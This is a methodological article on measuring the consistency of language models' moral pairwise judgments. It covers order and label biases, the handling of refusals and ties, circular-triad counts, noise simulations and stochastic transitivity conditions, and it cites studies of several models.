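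Two of the variants help to separate a preference for a position from a preference for a label. One swaps the labels and leaves the scenarios in place, and the other swaps the scenarios and leaves the labels in place. A model that always picks the second position changes its choice of scenario only when the scenarios are swapped, whereas a model that always picks "Case 2" changes it in both variants. Mistral 7B changed 10% of its answers when the labels moved and 78% when the scenarios did. Oh and Demberg attribute this to a preference for one label, but a preference for one position seems to fit the numbers better.

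Strong preferences were less sensitive to changes in option order, labels and wording. Llama 3.1 70B was most consistent about saving more lives and about saving humans over pets. Accuracy was high across the prompt variations when one option killed people and the other spared them.

Mazeika and colleagues reached a much more favorable conclusion. They changed the labels on their outcomes to pairs such as "Red" and "Blue" or "Alpha" and "Beta", translated the questions into six other languages, and added typing errors. The fitted scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across all of these versions. The models were more capable than most of those Oh and Demberg tested, but the measure was also more forgiving. Scores for 500 very different outcomes can correlate strongly even if many comparisons between neighboring outcomes reverse. (Whether exchange rates between lives survive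 rewording is a separate question.)

Longer moral questions give wording more opportunities to affect the answer. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses 2,939 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models assigned blame in the original posts and in versions that another model had rewritten. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%, although two reviewers who checked 100 rewritten dilemmas found the central conflict intact in every one.

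They judge the effect of trivial edits to be mostly noise, because the models disagreed with themselves in 4% to 13% of dilemmas when asked the same thing three times. That comparison overstates the noise. It counts any disagreement among three runs, but a verdict counts as changed only when one new answer differs from the usual one, which happens less often by chance. For GPT-4.1, the three runs disagreed in 3.9% of dilemmas, which implies that chance alone would change roughly 1% to 3% of verdicts. Trivial edits changed 7.3%, so they probably had a small effect of their own.

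The format of the request also affected verdicts. On 100 unedited dilemmas, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) changed 22.5%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 7.5%, because the 100 dilemmas included equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, which overrepresented the unstable kinds. Four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the larger set of 1,200 texts from which the dilemmas came.

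In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. They simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user described a dilemma with one reason for acting and one against. Reversing the order of the two reasons changed the model's judgment in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. They used a single random seed, so some of these changes are probably due to variation between runs.

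Whether a wording effect on single verdicts can also cause cycles depends on whether the wording stays the same in every pair. If an act sounds worse because it is described in the first person, and that description is identical in every pair, the wording raises its apparent wrongness equally against every rival. This can move the act up a ranking by wrongness, but it can't by itself create a cycle. Wording that changes from one pair to the next can. Swapping the order of the options fixes neither problem, because each description moves with its item.

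### A counterbalancing procedure

Counterbalancing means showing the items in every arrangement equally often, so that a bias, such as a preference for the first option, favors each item equally, though the model still has the bias. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose among ten responses to cultural dilemmas, with each response appearing in every position about equally often. The models leaned slightly toward the first position. For example, when they chose the response representing Confucian Asia, it was listed first 15.6% of the time, compared with the 10% expected without position bias.

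For the ten-item study described earlier, with 45 pairs and 100 answers per pair, the procedure is as follows.

1. Write each item once, in the same grammatical person and at a similar length, and never reword it between pairs.
2. Show each pair in four arrangements, with each item in each position and under each label. Use a new conversation for every answer. Collecting 25 answers per arrangement keeps the total at 4,500. Chawla and colleagues randomized the labels instead, which also works if the tester records which label each item had.
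3. Estimate one preference for each pair, together with a position bias and a label bias, on the log-odds scale. Give every pair its own preference so that the fit leaves room for cycles.
4. Check whether the biases are similar across pairs. If they differ widely, also count cycles in each order separately, because pooling can manufacture a ranking. Wasson and colleagues found that pooled answers had a transitive structure that matched none of the individual sets of choices.
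5. Mark a pair as undecided if its corrected preference is too close to 50% to call. Do not settle it with a coin flip.
6. Repeat the whole set with the opposite polarity, and again with a paraphrased question. This triples the cost to 13,500 answers. Reverse the opposite-polarity answers before comparing them with the others.
7. Count cycles within each set, never across sets, and list the cycles that appear in all three separately from those that depend on one version of the question.

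## Handling refusals, ties and declared indifference

In some pairwise comparisons, the model chooses neither item. Depending on how a tester records these replies, the same set of answers can contain no cycles or as many as the number of items allows.

### Why a choice may be missing

When a reply yields no recorded choice, the model may have declined to rank the items (refusal), judged them equally wrong (indifference), judged neither one worse but denied that they are equal (incomparability), or made a choice that the tester's program could not read (format failure). A refusal doesn't show how the model would have ranked the items.

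A model that is indifferent between two items can still have complete preferences, but a model that finds them incomparable cannot. A refusal or a format failure doesn't settle whether a model's preferences are complete. Mazeika and colleagues used the average confidence of a model's choices as a proxy for completeness, and found that larger models were more confident. This proxy measures decisiveness, which is different from completeness. A model that judged half of all pairs exactly equal would have complete preferences but score poorly. A model that found two items incomparable would still have to choose one, because the test was a forced choice.

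Current frontier models refuse few moral questions, and their refusals cluster on particular topics. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 1.35 million requests. About 4.3% of the replies counted as refusals, and most concerned two veterinary dilemmas. With reasoning off or at low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 requests to rate the options in those two dilemmas. With a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, it refused none. The model had also begun refusing the same dilemmas between two rounds of data collection, so a refusal rate applies only to the settings and date at which it was measured.

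Refusals cluster on particular items, so dropping them removes those items from the study. If a model refuses to compare one of ten acts with any of the others, the study loses 36 of its 120 triads.

Formatting failures can cluster too. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned at maximum effort, Huang's strict parser rejected 2,400 of its 6,912 answers to one set of yes/no questions. All but one were readable answers that the parser rejected for their formatting. Failures were more common on dilemmas where the model's own ratings showed only a weak preference, so discarding those answers would have removed a disproportionate number of close decisions, the ones most likely to produce cycles.

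Many published rates don't separate refusals from format failures. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) counts them together. In its dilemmas about people with a stated demographic identity, six of eight models made no choice in at most 0.2% of cases, compared with 12.4% for Gemma 2 9B and 17.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. Huang's study counted 121 replies from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as refusals. Of these, 118 discussed the dilemma but declined to rate a moral question on a numerical scale.

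A model can also reject both options and suggest another action. *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday dilemmas, examined 100 free-text answers that matched none of the listed options. In 62, the model referred the decision to a formal channel such as the police or the courts, and the other 38 were too general to act on. An answer like "call the police" expresses a preference, but it does not show which of the two listed options the model ranks lower.

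Models decline to choose far more often when offered a neutral option than when simply left free to avoid choosing. When Huang asked models to state in their own words what they would do, 97.5% of the replies committed to one course. *Mind the Gap* asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should take priority, and offered both "equal" and "it depends / cannot decide". Between 48.2% and 100% of answers were neutral, depending on the model. The questions were more abstract than Huang's, so "it depends" was often a sensible reply. Separate neutral options are still useful because they reveal differences that a single option would hide. Qwen 3 8B mostly chose "it depends", while Gemma 3 4B chose "equal" about 70% of the time.

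### Which ties break transitivity

A model's judgments of equal wrongness need not be transitive. Suppose a model calls two thefts equally wrong whenever the amounts differ by less than $50, and otherwise calls the larger one worse. It will judge a theft of $140 equal to both a theft of $100 and a theft of $180, but it will judge the theft of $180 worse than the theft of $100. These answers violate transitivity as economists define it, even though they all follow from one scale and one threshold. Mathematicians call this structure a semiorder.

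The table lists every kind of triad that can occur when a model may answer "equal".

| Answers | Fits a ranking with ties | Fits a scale with a threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A worse than B, B worse than C, A worse than C | Yes | Yes |
| A equal to B, both worse than C (or both less wrong) | Yes | Yes |
| All three equal | Yes | Yes |
| A equal to B, B equal to C, A worse than C | No | Yes |
| A worse than B, B worse than C, A equal to C | No | No |
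| A worse than B, B worse than C, C worse than A | No | No |

In the fifth row, A must be above B and B above C, each by more than the threshold, so A and C are too far apart to count as equal. Treating them as equal is a real violation of transitivity, although it is not a cycle.

For longer chains, the tester can trace a loop through the items and count the strict judgments and ties. Each step from an item to one that the model judges less wrong lowers the score by more than the threshold. Each step to an item that the model judges equal can raise the score by at most the threshold. Since the loop ends where it started, a threshold can explain the answers only if the ties outnumber the strict judgments. For example, no threshold can explain the answers "A worse than B, B equal to C, C worse than D, D equal to A", which contain two strict judgments and two ties. When every pair has a strict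 judgment or a tie, the tester only needs to check loops of three and four items.

The same rule helps distinguish indifference from incomparability. Suppose a model says that a theft of $100 and a cruel insult are equally wrong. The tester raises the theft to $200, then $300, and confirms that the model judges each theft worse than the one before. If the model is indifferent and registers only differences above a threshold, it may still call the $200 theft equal to the insult, but it must judge the $300 theft worse. If it keeps answering "equal", it probably either finds the two acts incomparable or gives neutral answers by default.

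Incomplete preferences are different from cyclic ones. If a model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, and the tester has no answer for A and C, the ranking A, B, C (from worst to best) still fits. A set of strict judgments fits at least one ranking if and only if it contains no cycle. The tester can find such a ranking by repeatedly removing an item that no remaining item beats. But if the model says that A and C are incomparable, its answers violate transitivity, which requires A to be worse than C. A tester should therefore not record "these are incomparable" as missing data.

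### Coding the same answers in different ways

Suppose a tester asks a model which of two acts is worse, for every pair among four acts (A, B, C and D), and repeats each question 100 times. The model judges A worse than B in 90 replies. It judges B worse than C, B worse than D, and C worse than D in 80 replies each. When it compares A with C, or A with D, 70 replies name neither act as worse, 10 name A, and 20 name the other act. The table shows the results of coding those two pairs in different ways.

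| Coding | Complete triads | Cycles | Ties that no threshold explains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop the replies that name neither act | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Drop both pairs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Give each act half of those replies, and let the majority win | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Record both pairs as 50–50 ties | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Offer "equal", which the model picks for both pairs | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Force a choice | 4 | 0, 1 or 2 | 0 |
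| Force a choice, then correct for a shared rate of random choice | 4 | Same as before correction | 0 |

**Dropping replies or pairs.** Dropping the 70 replies leaves a 20 to 10 majority against A in both pairs, which creates the cycles A, B, C and A, B, D, the most possible with four items. But each majority comes from only 30 replies, and 30 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about 10% of the time. Dropping both pairs instead removes three of the four triads, so the test can no longer find either cycle.

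Dropping neutral answers can also make a ranking look more reliable than it is. *Mind the Gap* excluded them and then compared each model's ranking of values with the ranking implied by its forced choices in dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, probably because the remaining comparisons were those where it had a clear preference. When the models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, so few decisive choices remained that many correlations fell to near zero or below. Chawla and colleagues also dropped ties from their human data on jokes, where raters could answer that neither joke was funnier.

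Recording the 70 replies as 50–50 gives A 45 votes and the other act 55. Adding the same number to both sides never changes the leader, so the cycles remain if a simple majority decides. If a preference requires at least 60%, both pairs become ties and the cycles disappear. The model has then judged A worse than B, and B worse than C and D, while treating A as equal to C and D. No indifference threshold explains those answers, but a tester who counts only cycles would miss the problem.

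Offering "equal" as an option gives the same result in the example if the model uses it only for those two pairs. If the model also calls B equal to C and to D, every triad fits a threshold, but the loop from A to B to C to D and back to A still does not. Offering "equal" also reduces cycles for reasons unrelated to consistency. A model that picks at random among "first", "second" and "equal" produces a cycle in about 7% of triads (2 in 27), compared with 25% in a forced choice. A fall in the cycle count after adding the option is therefore not evidence that a model's judgments are consistent.

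Forcing a choice makes every triad testable, but the answers may be arbitrary. If the model decides the two difficult pairs by coin flip, the tester will find two cycles half the time, one cycle a quarter of the time, and none a quarter of the time.

**Modeling random choice.** Chawla and colleagues note that models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical situations and may say that they are picking at random. They therefore assume that a model flips a fair coin in a fraction α of its answers and otherwise follows its scores:

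P(A over B) = α/2 + (1 − α) σ(θ(A) − θ(B))

Here θ is an item's score, and σ converts a difference in log-odds into a probability. In the example, suppose that C and D each beat A in 55% of forced answers and that α is 0.2. Removing the random answers raises both figures to about 56%, so both cycles remain. A single α moves every preference toward 50% by the same proportion, so it never changes which item wins.

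A shared α also cannot describe a model that guesses only on difficult pairs. Giving each pair its own α doesn't solve this, because a 55% preference could come from either a slight leaning with no guessing or a firm preference with guessing in 90% of answers. Fitting the formula with one set of scores would also rule out cycles in advance. Chawla and colleagues avoid this by using the parameter within a mixture of several rankings.

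### Whether neutral answers reveal or conceal preferences

Mazeika and colleagues reported, from forced choices, that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how a neutral option affects this result. Using the same 11 countries, they asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, presenting every pair in both orders, three times each. On a four-point scale from strongly preferring one option to strongly preferring the other, GPT-4o favored some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose "No preference" every time.

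Khan and colleagues conclude that models' preferences among nationalities are largely constructed in response to the format of the question. Their result shows that GPT-4o does not rank nationalities when it can answer "No preference". It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o is indifferent, because that answer could also be a learned way of avoiding a sensitive question. They compared only one life with one life. Comparing one life in one country with several in another would help separate indifference from avoidance, since a model that values all lives equally should choose the larger number.

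Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, argue that neutral answers can conceal a preference. They tested ten open-weight models for social bias by asking them to choose between groups or between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical statements. Adding the option "Prefer not to answer" often left the remaining choices about as lopsided as before. On the RedditBias test, Llama 3.1 70B chose the neutral option 19.9% of the time. The gap between its two kinds of definite answer was 74.6 percentage points without that option and 80.4 with it.

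The evidence is less clear where models often chose the neutral option. On BBQ, a test whose questions lack the information needed to answer them, the ten models chose it between 80.5% and 99.7% of the time. Compared with forced choice, the gap among the remaining answers shrank by about 6 to 29 points in nine of the ten models. Most models still showed some bias, but much of the bias in their forced choices disappeared when they could decline to answer.

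Marcuzzi and colleagues also examined replies in which a model said it was choosing at random. If that were true, it would pick the same group about half the time when the order of the options was swapped. In 45 of 50 combinations of model and test, it picked the same group more than 55% of the time. They found these replies by keyword search, which they acknowledge is fragile. Still, a tester should record "I'll choose randomly: B" as a choice of B, and use the answers in both orders to check whether the choice was random.

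It is useful to test for cycles both with and without an "equal" option. If a model calls three acts equally wrong when it has that option, a cycle in its forced choices shows only how it breaks ties. That still matters for a system that has to choose, such as one that assigns the last ambulance. A cycle among pairs that the model ranks even when it could answer "equal" is much stronger evidence of inconsistent moral judgments.

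### What a report should disclose

For each pair, a report should give separate counts of refusals, "equal" answers, judgments of incomparability and unreadable replies. It should quote the neutral options word for word and give the number of triads that were complete after any exclusions. The tester should choose the coding rule before counting cycles, and then show the count under at least one other rule. The report should put cycles, ties that a threshold explains and ties that no threshold explains in separate columns.

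If another model sorts the replies, researchers should name it and report how often a second judge agreed with it. Huang used judges from two model families, which agreed on 99.3% of the free-text replies that both scored. All 159 disagreements were about whether a reply committed to a course of action, so a human should check a sample of those borderline cases.

The report should also give the query dates alongside the model version and settings, because refusal rates can change over time. Wasson and colleagues, for example, queried their five models between January 26 and April 18, 2026.

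## Counting cycles and judging whether the count is high

Once every pair of acts has a recorded answer, a tester can draw the acts as points and connect each pair with an arrow from the act the model judged worse to the other. If the answers fit a ranking, the tester can line up the acts so that every arrow points the same way, which is impossible when three arrows form a circle. Statisticians call such a circle a circular triad, and a tester can count them with a few sums. Judging whether the count is high is harder, because noise alone produces some circular triads, and more of them when the acts are similar.

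### Counting circular triads

In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a formula that gives the number of circular triads from each item's wins. An act wins a comparison when the model judges it worse. In every triad that is not circular, exactly one act beats the other two. An act with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 triads, one for each pair of acts it beats. Adding up these figures counts every noncircular triad once, and the remaining triads are circular:

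T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2

Here T is the number of circular triads, n is the number of items, and the sum runs over the items' wins.

Suppose seven acts have 6, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins. Seven acts make 35 triads. The wins account for 15, 6, 6, 3, 1, 0 and 0 noncircular triads, or 31 in total, so 4 triads are circular.

The formula works only if every pair has a winner. Allowing ties raises the largest possible number of inconsistent triads among four items from two to four, according to *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017). A tester with ties or undecided pairs should have a program check each triad separately.

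A count of zero circular triads also rules out longer cycles, as long as every pair has a winner. The earlier argument for four items extends to a cycle of any length, because the arrow between two acts that are two steps apart in the cycle either completes a circular triad or leaves a cycle that is one act shorter.

### Comparing the count with chance

Kendall and Babington Smith also defined a coefficient of consistency, 1 − T/Tmax, where T is the number of circular triads and Tmax is the largest number that n items allow. Tmax equals n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. *The maximum number of strongly connected subtournaments* (1965) explains that the maximum occurs when the items have as close to the same number of wins as possible. For seven acts, Tmax is 14, so 4 circular triads give a coefficient of 1 − 4/14, or about 0.71.

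A coefficient of 0 means the answers are as cyclic as possible, not that they are random. If each answer were a coin flip, a quarter of triads would be circular on average, and the coefficient would depend on the number of items.

| Items | Triads | Maximum circular triads | Average from coin flips | Coefficient at that average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 35 | 14 | 8.75 | 0.375 |
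| 10 | 120 | 40 | 30 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 19,600 | 5,200 | 4,900 | 0.06 |

R Documentation's *Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)*, which describes a function for these calculations, includes an example from the 1940 paper in which a dog chose between pairs of six foods. Five of the 20 triads were circular, giving a coefficient of 0.375. A comment in the example describes this as "moderate consistency", but coin flips would also produce 5 circular triads on average.

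The answers about the seven acts contained 4 circular triads, compared with an average of 8.75 for coin flips. Of the 2,097,152 possible answer patterns for seven items, 144,480 have four or fewer circular triads. A model that flipped a coin for every pair would therefore get four or fewer about 7% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence of consistency. With ten acts, a coefficient of 0.70 would be much stronger evidence, because it means 12 circular triads, while coin flips produce an average of 30 with a standard deviation of about 4.7.

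### Counting the fewest reversals

A tester can also count the fewest arrows that would have to be reversed for the answers to fit a ranking. Ali, Cook and Kress (1986), in *On the Minimum Violations Ranking of a Tournament*, define the best ranking as the one that contradicts the fewest results. For ten acts, a computer can try all 3.6 million rankings, but exact searches become impractical as the number of acts grows.

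Two sets of answers with the same win counts can need different numbers of reversals to remove every cycle. Call the seven acts A to G, and suppose the model judges each act worse than all those after it in the alphabet, except that it judges G worse than B. B and G then form a circular triad with each of C, D, E and F, and reversing the arrow between B and G removes all four. Now suppose the only exceptions are that the model judges D worse than B, and G worse than D. The win counts are still 6, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, so there are still four circular triads. But the triad of B, C and D has no arrow in common with the triad of D, E and G, so the answers need two reversals.

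The fewest-reversals measure and the count of circular triads can disagree about which of two models is less consistent. Suppose one model ranks ten acts consistently, except that it judges the least serious worse than the most serious. It has eight circular triads and needs one reversal. Another model also follows a ranking, except that the three acts in each of places 1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 to 9 form a cycle. It has three circular triads and needs three reversals.

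If reversing one choice would remove many circular triads, the tester should ask about that pair again before reporting any of them. Four of the dog's five circular triads depend on its choice of apple over meat. Counting the circular triads that contain each act also helps, since an act that appears in most of them may have an ambiguous description. *Intransivity on paired-comparisons instruments*, a University of Minnesota study, examined whether circular triads come from particular items or from the set as a whole.

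Counting reversals also treats a narrow majority like a unanimous one. *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices* (Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker, 1995) gives an example in which a judge compares each pair of four items three times. The judge picks w over x and w over y two times out of three, but picks x over y, x over z, y over z and z over w every time. The ranking with the fewest reversals is w, x, y, z. Its only reversal is the unanimous choice of z over w, and it contradicts five individual answers in total. The ranking x, y, z, w reverses two pairs, both decided two to one, and contradicts only four answers. A tester who repeats each question should therefore look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers.

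Some papers use a third measure, the share of items that belong to at least one cycle. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report 67.96% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, which compared answers to open-ended questions. A high share doesn't necessarily mean that a judge is very inconsistent, because one arrow can put every item in a cycle. In the example of the model that misplaces only the least serious of ten acts, 8 of the 120 triads are circular, yet all ten acts lie on a cycle. Yu and colleagues also record a tie when the winner depends on the order of the options, and they count ties as links in both directions. Three items can therefore count as nontransitive if the model ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C, a pattern that a threshold of indifference would explain.

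### Cycles that come from sampling noise

All these measures start from one arrow per pair, and the arrow can be wrong. Suppose a model has a 0.6 probability of judging A worse than B, and the tester asks ten times. The model will judge B worse in most of its answers about one time in six, and its answers will split evenly about one time in five.

Sampling errors can create cycles even when the model's answers follow a consistent ranking. Suppose the model judges A worse than B with probability 0.6, B worse than C with probability 0.6, and A worse than C with probability 0.69, as the Bradley–Terry model implies. With ten answers per pair, the majorities will form a cycle about 4% of the time. With 100 answers per pair, this falls to about 0.03%.

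Noise can also hide a cycle. If the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, each with probability 0.6, the cycle will appear only about a quarter of the time with ten answers per pair and 92% of the time with 100.

Maas and colleagues argue that a cycle is more likely to be genuine if the judge gave the same answer every time on each of its pairs. Their method for building a ranking stops when it finds such a cycle, so that the researcher can reconsider the assumption of transitivity. But unanimity is weak evidence when there are few repetitions. In their simulations of judges who had a true ranking but answered with some noise, 10% of data sets with 15 items and three answers per pair contained a cycle made entirely of unanimous choices. With five answers per pair, 1% did.

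To see how much a particular cycle depends on sampling luck, the tester can use a bootstrap, drawing new sets of answers at random, with replacement, from the ones already collected and checking how often the cycle reappears. If the model split 9 to 1 on each of the three pairs, the cycle will reappear in more than 99% of the resamples. If it split 6 to 4 on each, the cycle will reappear in about 26%. The tester shouldn't use the average number of cycles across resamples to estimate the true number, because resampling adds a second round of noise and usually raises the count.

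A bootstrap over repeated answers is useless if the tester read the probabilities from the first token or sampled at a temperature of zero. In those cases the tester can resample the wordings of the question instead.

A low count does not guarantee a reproducible ranking either. A model that picked a new ranking at random for each run, and followed it throughout, would never produce a cycle. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder form of this in three small open models that were asked which of two homeless households, or which of two emergency patients, should get help first. Llama 3 8B had the highest coefficient of consistency on all four data sets. Qwen2.5 7B had the lowest on three, but its final rankings agreed best from one run to the next on all four. A tester should therefore run the whole set of comparisons at least twice.

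### Simulating a model with one noisy ranking

Coin flips are a low bar, because a model with only a faint preference order will beat them. A more useful question is whether a model with a single ranking and ordinary noise would have produced as many cycles as the tester found. The tester can answer it by simulation:

1. Fit one score per item to all the answers, using the Bradley–Terry or Thurstone model, along with any position and label biases.
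2. Use the fitted probabilities to generate a new set of answers, with the same number of answers per pair and the same arrangements.
3. Apply the same rules for ties and undecided pairs, and count the circular triads.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times, and record how often the simulated count is at least as high as the real one.

If only 1% of the simulations have at least as many circular triads as the real answers, noise around that single scale is an unlikely explanation. The language model could still have a ranking, because the scale may describe its noise badly. Suppose it names the worse act 60% of the time, whether the two acts are nearly equal or far apart. It follows one ranking on every pair, but it will produce more cycles than the Bradley–Terry model predicts, because Bradley–Terry assumes that distant pairs are easy to judge. Tests on the choice probabilities can distinguish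 a language model like this from one with no ranking.

The simulation should include every step of the real procedure, because the coin-flip baseline can differ from the textbook 25%. Mazeika and colleagues fed random answers through their own procedure and reported a log probability of −0.484 for a cycle, which is about 33% if the logarithm is base 10. How the procedure handles ties may explain the difference.

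Real cycles can exist even when the count matches the simulations. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, planted two overlapping cycles among 30 items and simulated ten comparisons per pair. The circular-triad count detected the cycles only 7.8% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. Thirty items form 4,060 triads, so a few real cycles are hard to distinguish from those that noise creates.

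Their alternative detected the planted cycles 81.8% of the time. It fits one score per item, subtracts the difference between two items' scores from that pair's average result, and sums the squares over all pairs. Part of its advantage comes from the simulated data, which gave a numerical margin for each comparison, whereas a forced choice gives only a winner. A circular-triad count that used the margins detected the cycles 49.6% of the time.

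A tester can apply the same idea to forced choices by comparing each pair's observed choice rate with the fitted one, and can use the simulated answers to see how large a total gap to expect. But a large gap can occur without a cycle. If a model judges A worse than B 90% of the time, B worse than C 90% of the time, and A worse than C 55% of the time, its answers fit the scale badly but contain no cycle.

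### When some pairs are missing

In large studies, most triads lack at least one answer. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare 8,965 of the 124,750 pairs among their 500 outcomes, or 7.2%. If they had chosen those pairs at random, about 0.04% of triads (0.072³) would have all three answers, or about 7,700 of 20.7 million.

Even a tiny sample gives an unbiased estimate if the choice of pairs has nothing to do with the answers. On average, the share of circular triads among the complete ones equals the share among all triads. Pokharel and colleagues prove this and use it for their larger data sets, in which they asked about a random 40% of the pairs.

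The adaptive selection that Mazeika and colleagues used breaks this condition because it draws most pairs, where possible, from the 10% of unasked pairs with the closest fitted averages. To simplify, suppose all 8,965 pairs joined outcomes within 25 places of each other in a ranking of 500 outcomes. The answers would then contain about 55,000 complete triads, none spanning more than 25 places, while a random triad would span about 250 on average.

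Sampling triads at random from such a collection does not make them representative. Mazeika and colleagues report a cycle rate of under 1% for the largest models. If that rate comes from close triads like these, where noise produces the most cycles, it understates how consistent those models are.

A tester with hundreds of items can avoid the problem by drawing triads at random and asking about all three pairs in each. A thousand triads need about 3,000 pairs. With 500 items, few triads share a pair, so they are nearly independent. If 1% of all triads are circular, the estimate will usually fall between 0.4% and 1.6%. Pokharel and colleagues recommend starting with a small complete set, and they used 30 items, or 435 pairs.

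A design cannot detect cycles if it compares each new act with only one earlier act, because the arrows never form a closed loop and any set of answers fits a ranking. With other incomplete designs, the tester should search for cycles of every length, not only circular triads. Yu and colleagues use Tarjan's algorithm, a standard method that finds every item on a cycle in a single pass through the arrows.

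### Why rates from different sets of items are not comparable

The rate of circular triads depends heavily on how similar the items are. The table shows the average rate for an imaginary language model that follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with evenly spaced acts and one answer per pair.

| Acts | Gap between neighbors, in log-odds | Chance of naming the worse of two neighbors | Circular triads |
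| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 88% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 60% | 11.5% |
| 500 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.01% |

The imaginary model has one ranking and the same kind of noise in every row. The share of triads that are circular is 46 times as high for ten similar acts as for ten distinct ones. Extending the list to 500 acts with the same small gaps brings this rate close to zero, because most triads then contain acts that are very far apart. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced items, the number of circular triads grows in proportion to the number of items. The total number of triads grows with the cube of the number of items, so the rate falls with the square. This holds only if the new items extend the range. Adding the extra acts between the original ten would not lower the rate.

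Pokharel and colleagues found that the rate of circular triads for their three models stayed roughly constant as the number of items grew, and they concluded that the models' noise does not follow the Bradley–Terry pattern. Their design cannot support that conclusion, because they varied the number of items by drawing random subsets from each full data set, and a random subset has the same rate as the full set on average, whatever process produced the answers. In their complete 30-item sets, they also showed each pair in a randomly chosen order, so position bias probably accounts for some of the circular triads.

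Published cycle rates of 1% for one model and 5% for another show little unless both models judged the same items. On the same items, a model that rates the acts as nearly equal will still produce more cycles than one that distinguishes them sharply, even if each follows a single ranking. A fairer comparison subtracts each model's simulated count from its real one.

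## Testing whether choice probabilities fit any ranking

A majority arrow shows which of two acts a model usually judges worse, but not how often. A model that judges A worse than B 51% of the time gets the same arrow as one that does so every time. The same arrows can therefore have very different explanations, and a tester needs the choice probabilities to tell them apart.

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a dissertation adviser choosing where on campus to meet a student. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle only because she picks whichever place is nearer and teaches in a different building on each of three days.

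The other adviser picks the alumni center over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70% of the time. His majority choices form a ranking, but he can't always be picking the nearest place. If he were, the library would be nearer than the alumni center at most 10% of the time, and the coffee shop would be nearer than the library at most 10% of the time. The coffee shop could then be nearer than the alumni center at most 20% of the time, but he picks it over the alumni center 30% of the time.

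### Four conditions on the probabilities

Let P(AB) be the probability that a model judges A worse than B. Weak stochastic transitivity holds if a single ranking fits all the majority preferences, meaning that P(AB) is at least 1/2 whenever it ranks A as worse than B.

The strict version raises the requirement from half to 90% on every pair. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) write it as a rule about triads, in which P(AC) must be at least 0.9 if P(AB) and P(BC) both are. A model that never reaches 90% on any pair satisfies this rule as written. Wasson and colleagues rule this out by also requiring the model to choose one option at least 90% of the time on every pair.

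Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if P(AB) and P(BC) are both at least one half, P(AC) is at least as large as the larger of the two. The second adviser fails this condition because P(AC) is 70%, which is less than 90%.

A ranking mixture assumes that each answer follows a complete ranking drawn at random from several. Suppose a drawn ranking puts C above A. Then it must also put B above A or C above B, because otherwise A would be above B and B above C. So P(CA) can't be larger than P(BA) and P(CB) added together, which is the same as

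P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1

This is the triangle inequality, and it must hold for every labeling of the three items. For the second adviser, the left side is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1.

The inequality also implies that P(AB), P(BC) and P(CA) add up to at most 2, so the three majorities in a cycle produced by a mixture of rankings can average at most two-thirds. The first adviser is exactly at that limit. If a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, each 80% of the time, no mixture of rankings can produce the cycle.

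| P(AB) | P(BC) | P(AC) | Weak | 90% on every pair | Strong | Mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.69 | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

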